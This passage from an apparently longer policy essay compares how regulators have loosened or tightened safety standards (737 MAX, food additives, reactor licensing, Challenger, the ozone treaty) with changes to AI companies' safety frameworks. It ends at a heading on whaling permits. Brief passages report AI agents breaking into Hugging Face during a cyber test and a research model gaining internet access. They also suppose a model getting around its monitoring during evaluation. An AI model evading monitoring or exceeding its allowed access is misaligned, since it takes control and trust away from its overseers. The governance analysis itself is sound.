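The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check every part. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

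The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when it was climbing too steeply, as measured by one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still contained the lower figure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test and did not tell the agency. Two MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the sensor failed, killing 346 people.

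In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the company's FAA representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". They were evaluating their employer's product while their colleagues were trying to deliver it on time.

Delegation had worked well for years, as shown by the almost complete absence of fatal crashes on American airlines in the decade before 2018. In January 2020, a committee of outside experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Congress largely agreed, and in December 2020 it passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with those employees.

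For AI, the way information reached the FAA is probably more worrying than the number of checks it delegated. Officials had approved a weak version of MCAS and did not know that a stronger one had replaced it. A developer may likewise change a model after its safety review, by giving it new tools or more computing time for each answer. An authority that relies on the developer's staff would learn of the change only if those staff thought it worth reporting.

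### The zero-risk rule for food additives

The 1958 law that created the "generally recognized as safe" exemption also contained the Delaney clause, one of the strictest standards in American regulation. Under the clause, no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food.

Chemists then became much better at detecting traces, so the clause applied to more and more substances without being amended. By the 1980s officials thought some of the risks were absurdly small. The FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes under a matching clause for colors, estimating that one of them would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion people over a lifetime. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception for such small risks.

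The Environmental Protection Agency made a similar attempt for pesticides in 1988, when it decided to allow residues if the lifetime cancer risk was negligible, roughly one in a million. Another appeals court rejected this in 1992, in *Les v. Reilly*. Without faulting the agency's science, the judges held that the statute was clear and that only Congress could change it.

In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The new law was stricter in some respects, with an extra margin of safety for children, and the House passed it with no votes against. The clause still applies to other additives, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in rats.

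The absolute wording therefore kept officials from loosening the rule for decades, even though they sincerely believed it was too strict. If the clause had banned "unreasonable" cancer risks, the agencies could have adopted the one-in-a-million test without the agreement of any judge or legislator. The drawback was that some harmless substances stayed illegal. The rule also depended on private groups willing to sue, and a ban on superintelligence would need to give somebody the right to sue.

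### The 2025 order on reactor licensing

A government can also tell a regulator to be less cautious. President Trump did this on May 23, 2025, in an order that criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the downsides of its caution. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the NRC to decide within 18 months whether to allow a new reactor, and enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants. The NRC must consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. The order also gave it 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to rewrite its regulations.

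The commission missed that date for much of the work. It normally completes three to six rulemakings a year and had 33 under way in May 2026, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the final rules on radiation, environmental review and reactor licensing in February 2027.

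Three changes that the commission announced this autumn affect how it reviews an application, without formally lowering what a reactor must achieve:

- Applicants may use test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorized (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- Hearings on disputed licenses, which often took years, should end in about a year, or six months for the simplest cases (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
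- The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

The final rule on test data was milder than Trump's order. Trump had wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (July 2025) cited press reports that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had told the commission's leaders to expect to approve such reactors. Under the final rule, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor. The slow process of proposing the rule and answering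 136 public comments may have helped to soften it.

A proposal on radiation goes further. American facilities must keep doses under fixed limits, and also "as low as reasonably achievable" below them. The commission wants to replace the second requirement with a list of measures that grow stricter as doses approach the limit. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, says this only removes ambiguity. The industry expects doses to stay low because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases.

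The old requirement rests on the assumption that every bit of radiation adds some cancer risk. In 2021 the commission rejected petitions to abandon this assumption because the evidence for doing so was not convincing. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even at low levels, which if anything supports the assumption. Trump's order still says that it lacks a sound scientific basis. When Senator Patty Murray asked for more than 45 days of public comment on the proposal, Nieh (2026) refused.

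The commission has also lost people who could spot mistakes. In May, commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). After Christopher Hanson's dismissal, the two remaining Democratic commissioners said they might be fired at any time. ProPublica obtained records of a 2025 meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer now at the Energy Department, told colleagues to assume that the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Nieh denies any loss of independence and told Reuters that the commission "will not issue a decision if it's not safe" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

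Supporters of the overhaul have a reasonable case. American companies have completed only three reactors in 25 years, and many of the rules were written for large water-cooled plants. A required fence height makes little sense for a small reactor buried underground. Congress had already told the commission in 2024, under President Biden, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The commission has since granted a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming and renewed one plant's license in under 12 months, and no accident has followed.

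There is strong evidence that the commission has become less independent, but it is too early to know whether the reactors will be less safe, because most of them have not been built yet. One licensing official told ProPublica that at this speed it was hard to tell whether the commission was cutting needless procedure or reducing safety. A president could give an AI licensing authority a similar order without Congress amending the ban.

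### Getting used to warning signs

Officials can also lower a standard without outside pressure, because they get used to a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

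The engineers' design for the space shuttle allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When they found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, they investigated and judged it acceptable because tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. Later flights came back with more damage, and each time the engineers explained it and widened the range they considered normal. In 1985 one primary ring failed to seal. Managers formally made the problem a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight that followed.

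Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. But on the evening before the last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer objected because the forecast was far colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data, and the manufacturer's managers then overruled them. By then the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the launch was unsafe.

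The earlier flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the method used above for test records, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent per flight, with 95 percent confidence. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate of about 1.5 percent. After the second loss, in 2003, investigators found that NASA had, in much the same way, come to accept foam strikes on the shuttle.

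AI evaluators face the same temptation. If a model tries to get around its monitoring during a test and does no damage, a reviewer may record this as a known behavior with an adequate safeguard. When the next model does it more often, the reviewer will probably compare that model with the previous one rather than with the original expectation that this would never happen.

### Trying again until the test is passed

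A standard can become easier to meet even if officials apply it perfectly consistently, because applicants may try more than once. If an unsafe system has probability a of passing a test by mistake, the chance that it passes at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a at 5 percent and ten tries, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

| Chance of wrongly passing one try | After 3 tries | After 10 tries | After 20 tries |
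|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe, and the review always passes safe models but also passes an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. With one try each, about one unsafe model gets through, so roughly 1 percent of the approved models are unsafe. With up to ten tries each, about eight get through, and roughly 9 percent of the approved models are unsafe. To keep an unsafe model's chance of approval at 5 percent over ten tries, the authority would have to cut the error rate per try to about 0.5 percent.

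Real attempts are not independent. If an authority runs the same test on the same model, it will probably get much the same result. But a developer who sees which questions the model failed can train it on those, and the model's chance of passing then rises with each attempt even if it is just as dangerous as before.

The FDA rejected flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, in 2010 and 2013, then approved it in 2015 with a black-box warning. By then the company had done more safety studies, and an advocacy campaign it helped fund had accused the FDA of sexism. The approval alone does not show how much each of these contributed. An AI licensing authority should at least publish the number of attempts with every approval and test each new attempt on questions the developer has not seen.

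### Standards that followed the evidence

Relaxing a standard is sometimes justified. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared accidentally creating a new disease. Researchers paused certain experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines that banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others.

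Evidence then accumulated that the risk was low. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used could not plausibly start an epidemic. NIH scientists inserted the DNA of a mouse virus into these bacteria inside a high-security laboratory, and reported in 1979 that mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps from late 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. No known epidemic has come from this work.

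Even this case is disputed. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition and the prospect of profit drove much of the relaxation of genetic engineering rules, and that the experiments covered only a few of the original fears. Her account is a warning that good evidence can coincide with strong pressure. Still, the scientists had named a specific danger and designed an experiment that could have confirmed it but did not.

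Standards have also become stricter. In 1960, American law allowed a company to sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. According to *Drug safety*, the disaster led many countries to set up agencies to monitor medicines. In 1962 Congress ended this automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

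It is also uncertain whether drug approval as a whole has become less safe since then. *How safe are new drugs?* examined Canadian approvals from 1990 to 2009 and found that the share later withdrawn, 4.2 percent overall, did not change from one five-year period to the next, which is some evidence against a steady decline. However, reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. According to the study, if officials became better at detecting harm after approval and still withdrew the same share, the review before approval may have become less strict.

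Most of the tightening in these cases came after visible harm: the birth defects, the injuries from mesh, and the two MAX crashes. A ban on superintelligence can't rely on this kind of correction, because there might be no chance to tighten the rules after the first visible failure.

### Telling learning from weakening

An authority approves a system if its estimate of the risk, p, is below the highest risk it accepts, t. It may start approving something it used to refuse because officials learned something about the danger that lowered p. It may also do so because it weakened its standard, either by raising t or by letting applicants claim a low p with less evidence than before. The two look the same from outside.

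One practical way to tell justified changes to a standard from unjustified ones is to ask whether officials could defend the change to someone who does not know which applicants are waiting, using only new evidence about the danger. Arguments about cost, foreign competition or delay do not count, because they concern how much risk to accept. It also helps to ask whether the opposite finding would have made the standard stricter. The NIH's mouse experiment passes, since infected mice would surely have kept the guidelines in place. The shuttle's safe returns fail, because NASA treated undamaged rings as proof of safety and damaged ones as proof that the design could tolerate damage.

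| Change | New evidence about the danger | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines, from 1978 | Experiments and expert review found a low risk | Mostly learning |
| Mesh cleared by comparison | Similarity to a device that was itself barely tested | Weakening |
| O-ring damage accepted | Too few flights to show safety | Weakening that looked like learning |
| Stronger MCAS under the old assessment | None | Weakening |
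| Pesticide law of 1996 | Better estimates of small risks | Partly learning, partly an open decision to accept more risk |
| Radiation proposal of 2026 | Nothing since 2021 that clearly favors the change | Weakening, unless the final rule supplies the evidence |

Dropping the condition of societal consensus on gene editing, as a committee did after 14 months, would also fail the test. A change that fails is not necessarily wrong, since voters may decide through their representatives to accept more risk for cheaper food or more electricity, as Congress did in 1996. But the people who make that decision should have the authority to make it and should say openly that they are accepting more risk. An official who quietly accepts a weaker safety argument also accepts more risk on everyone's behalf.

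The test is harder to apply to AI than to bacteria. Every model comes with hundreds of pages of test results, so a developer can always point to new evidence, but many of the results concern dangers that were never in doubt. When the authority sets a standard, it could reduce this problem by listing the findings that would justify relaxing it.

### Do regulators serve the industry?

The usual explanation for weak regulation is capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A few companies each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they pay for lobbyists and lawyers, while most of the millions of citizens affected have too little at stake to follow the subject. His evidence included state limits on truck weights in the 1930s, which tended to be higher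 in states with many farm trucks and lower where railroads competed most directly with trucks.

Stigler was mainly concerned with companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Critics accuse some AI companies of wanting licenses for this reason. In most of the cases above, applicants wanted less regulation, but his argument about incentives still applies. If a license is worth $10 billion to a developer and a wrong approval costs each of 300 million people an expected $100, the public's expected loss is $30 billion, three times the developer's gain, but no one will hire a lobbyist to avoid losing $100.

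Carpenter, who had studied the drug deadlines, and the historian David Moss think people allege capture far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they say anyone alleging it should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused the change. A regulator that agrees with a company may have been persuaded by good arguments. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a partly captured agency may still do more good than no agency. Stigler's followers often concluded that governments should deregulate, whereas Carpenter and Moss look for ways to protect regulators from capture.

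By their criteria, the reactor order is a stronger candidate than most. Documents that ProPublica saw show that nuclear companies received advance drafts of Trump's orders and could suggest edits, which is evidence of deliberate action. But someone who thinks the commission was far too cautious would deny that policy has moved away from the public interest, and the documents cannot settle that. Boeing's influence over its own certifiers is well documented, though Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

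Regulatory capture explains little about the Challenger disaster, because NASA both ran the shuttle and approved its launches. Rules that separate regulators from industry, such as a ban on taking jobs with license holders, would not have stopped engineers from getting used to eroded O-rings, but an outside reviewer who had never seen one might have.

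## How AI companies have changed their own release standards

AI companies largely decide for themselves when their products are safe enough to release. The leading companies use safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for, the safeguards they require for models with those capabilities, and what they will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI (2025) dates its own to December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks while competing with one another.

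### The first versions

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the 2023 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

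OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. If a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols. In the next version, from February 2025, the company wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold.

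### What had changed by late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

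| Company | Provision | Change | Date | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped | Feb. 2026 | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| Anthropic | RAND Security Level 4, the second-highest of five levels of protection against theft of a model | Loosened to a recommendation for the whole industry | Feb. 2026 | It makes sense only if other companies match it |
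| Anthropic | Time allowed between tests | Loosened from three months to six | Oct. 2024 | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| Anthropic | Security against insiders | Loosened to leave out more kinds of insider | May 2025 | None on its update page, which calls the revision minor |
| Anthropic | Safeguards already in use | Kept | Feb. 2026 | |
| Anthropic | Reports on the overall risk from its models | Added | Feb. 2026 | Transparency and accountability |
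| OpenAI | Rating of medium or lower before release | Loosened to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Apr. 2025 | The low and medium ratings had no practical role |
| OpenAI | Halt to development at the critical level | Kept, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Apr. 2025 | Such models present severe dangers |
| OpenAI | Persuasion | Dropped | Apr. 2025 | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
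| OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Loosened to a subject for research | Apr. 2025 | Full study requires classified information |
| OpenAI | AI that improves itself | Tightened into a separate category | Apr. 2025 | The risk is distinct and may be irreversible |
| Google DeepMind | Deceptive models, manipulation of users, resistance to shutdown | Added | Feb. and Sept. 2025 | New threats from more capable models |
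| Google DeepMind | Security against theft for misuse | Tightened to "Security Level 2+" | Apr. 2026 | Threats from insiders and well-resourced groups |

The three companies added testing and reporting requirements, but two of them weakened their promises to pause. Reporting takes staff time, whereas a pause can put a company behind its competitors.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached opposite conclusions about the same danger. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, arguing that the problem mostly needed society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the risks it tracks, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind tightened its standards more than the other two companies did, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that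 the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone else.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate protections. The 2023 rating already took safeguards into account, so the change was smaller than the report suggests. But a fixed rating gave staff a definite standard to cite. Under version 2, an internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the leadership may reject its advice.

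### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

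This change was a weakening under the test proposed earlier, because new evidence about the danger did not justify it. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, although Anthropic could still hope then that rivals or governments would follow its example. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many outside observers consider the change a broken commitment, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In September 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the superintelligence bill and quoted that promise as one the bill would enforce.

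Several smaller changes came when a standard was about to constrain a company. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the interval between rounds. It narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released its first model under that standard.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It published a rewritten policy two weeks later. In April it specified that the new threshold meant AI doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' productivity would probably double first, and the threshold would be reached later under Anthropic's reading. Anthropic called this a clarification and said the substance had not significantly changed. Outsiders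 can check the changes because the company publishes each version of the policy and marks the edits in most of them.

### Clauses about rivals

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

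The argument for such a clause is reasonable where the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent will look for the least protected model, so a strict filter on one model prevents less harm when an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is available.

But the clause can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies each let through one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that lets through one in 10. If the other three have clauses like OpenAI's, they could all argue for letting through one in 11. Each would still be stricter than the fourth company but would let through about 90 times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI's clause also doesn't require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival later improves.

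The condition about overall risk is a weak protection because each company applies it only to its own release. As with licenses, small risks can add up to a large one.

A rival's carelessness does not justify weaker safeguards against loss of control, because a second escaped model would add to the danger from the first. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers every category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

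Anthropic has widened the exception that lets it loosen its own restrictions. In 2023 it would have loosened them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By 2024 it might have done so if any developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The current policy's appendix on competitors commits Anthropic to delaying a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise would therefore seldom delay a model for longer than that.

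Competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. The spread of safety frameworks supports this account, and OpenAI acknowledged in version 2 of its framework that some of its reports paralleled Anthropic's. However, the practices that have spread this way have mostly been cheap to adopt.

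### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

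OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was its first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still working on the update two weeks before the announcement. It was therefore deciding which safeguards a critical model needed when it already had one it wanted to release.

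OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also added reviews before staff use, filling a gap left by its focus on release and further development under the 2023 framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had meanwhile reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

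### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

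As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can use better methods. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

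The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over AI research. In that case, the group expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait, like the one Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges and depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI accelerates its own development.

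The training delay still has a purpose despite the low estimate, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft. But the estimate does show that delaying one large run is a poor way to slow AI down. Outsiders also cannot easily verify the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

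### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could help answer such questions. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, roughly the access its own staff have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

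These evaluators can see what a published framework leaves out, such as whether staff follow it. But they can't stop a release, and each company chose its own evaluators.

### The same arguments before a licensing authority

A public licensing body would lose no sales by refusing a model, and its decisions would bind every company in the country. That would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI similarly argues for common rules because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. The companies weakened their own standards partly because each was acting alone, which gives some support to mandatory standards.

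Foreign competition would remain. If a Chinese company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, every American applicant could ask the authority to accept equally weak ones, using the same reasoning as OpenAI's clause, and the White House might agree with them. A statute could forbid officials to weaken safeguards because of a rival's release and leave that decision to the legislature. It could also require the authority to set the standard for each level of capability before any developer reaches it, and bar changes to a threshold while an affected application is pending.

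Governments have begun to regulate the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to justify material changes within 30 days. This requirement makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework, but companies still choose most of the content.

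The record is a limited guide to how officials would behave. It covers three companies over about three years, and for most of that time they faced no legal penalty for changing their standards. Company leaders stand to gain from a release in ways that officials would not, but they also know their models better and need a good reputation to recruit researchers. The texts alone cannot show whether the models became more dangerous, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, while a ban might have to last decades.

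## Permits under the ozone and whaling treaties, and what kept them strict

Two international bans have allowed exceptions by permit for decades, with opposite results. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, permitted use of the pesticide methyl bromide fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2026. Under the whaling convention of 1946, Japan killed more than 17,000 whales on scientific permits during a moratorium on commercial whaling. An important difference is that methyl bromide users needed the consent of the treaty's other members, while the whaling convention lets each government license its own citizens.

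### Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas. Farmers inject it into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and exporters use it to rid cargo of insects. Developed countries had to give it up for most purposes by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. After those dates a country could still ask for an exemption for a "critical" use, in four steps:

1. Growers applied to their own government, which chose whether to nominate their use for a particular year.
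2. A committee of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), with specialists from about 15 countries, reviewed the nomination and recommended an amount.
3. A meeting of the treaty's members approved a tonnage for that country, use and year.
4. The government licensed its growers within that tonnage, then reported what they had used and what stocks remained.

Each exemption ran out at the end of its year, and a country that wanted another had to apply again.

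The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* lists the criteria, which the members adopted in 1997. A government had to determine that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that growers had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that existing stocks would not suffice, that growers had minimized their use and emissions, and that somebody was making a proper effort to develop substitutes. A country therefore had to work toward not needing its exemption. The panel's mandate covered every criterion except market disruption, which each government judged for itself.

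If a nomination met only some of the criteria, the committee could recommend a smaller amount or ask for more information, as TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) explains. TEAP's figures give these totals for all countries:

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
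| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2020 | 111 | 89 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Approvals fell by an average of 35 percent a year, mostly because governments asked for less as growers adopted substitutes. Some governments probably asked for less because they expected a refusal. Actual refusals explain only a little of the decline, since the members approved 86 percent of what governments requested for 2005 and 80 percent for 2011.

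The system was also less strict in places than the totals suggest. The United States received 9,553 of the 16,050 tonnes for 2005, even though American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004. Some of that stock may have been unavailable to the growers who needed it. Israel's exemption rose by 10 percent in 2007, despite a 2004 decision that countries should avoid increases. The committee used each country's last approval as the baseline, which may have helped keep Australia's exemption between 29 and 31 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2023.

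The last exemption went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where the provincial government would not allow the main chemical alternatives because of concerns about groundwater. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, Canada had to subtract any available stocks from its 2.85-tonne exemption and report on how it carried out the decision. It had also committed not to apply for 2026. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no country applied this year.

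### The exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment

The same treaty categorically exempts two uses of methyl bromide. Countries may use any amount for quarantine (killing foreign pests that an authority wants to keep out) and for "pre-shipment" treatment (treating goods shortly before export to meet official requirements). Governments report the total but don't need approval.

The Ozone Secretariat (2023) put licensed use at 40 tonnes and exempt use at about 10,000 tonnes, or 250 times as much. According to TEAP, exempt use has since been about 8,000 tonnes a year, roughly 20 percent lower than a few years ago.

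Each country also decides what counts as quarantine. The United States is the only one that includes fumigating the soil of plant nurseries, for which American growers used up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2009. Other countries treated this as an ordinary use and phased it out. So Canada needed the consent of nearly 200 governments to fumigate one strawberry nursery with 2.85 tonnes, while American nurseries could use far more without that consent. TEAP thinks the American figure has fallen but has no accurate data, because the exemption doesn't require any.

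Pre-shipment treatment makes up about 35 percent of exempt use, and exporters have alternatives for most of it, according to TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025). Under the licensing procedure, an application could be refused if a feasible alternative existed.

The comparison is imperfect because the two devices did not cover the same uses. An invasive insect can do lasting damage, and some importing countries require methyl bromide, as India does for certain logs. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) points out that agricultural trade has grown, so exempt use per unit of trade may have fallen. Some countries also cut their use voluntarily. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, largely by treating logs with another gas or stripping their bark, though it moved some of the fumigation to India. Still, the American nurseries and the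 pre-shipment figures suggest that the exemption allowed some uses to continue that a licensing body would have ended.

### Japan's whaling permits

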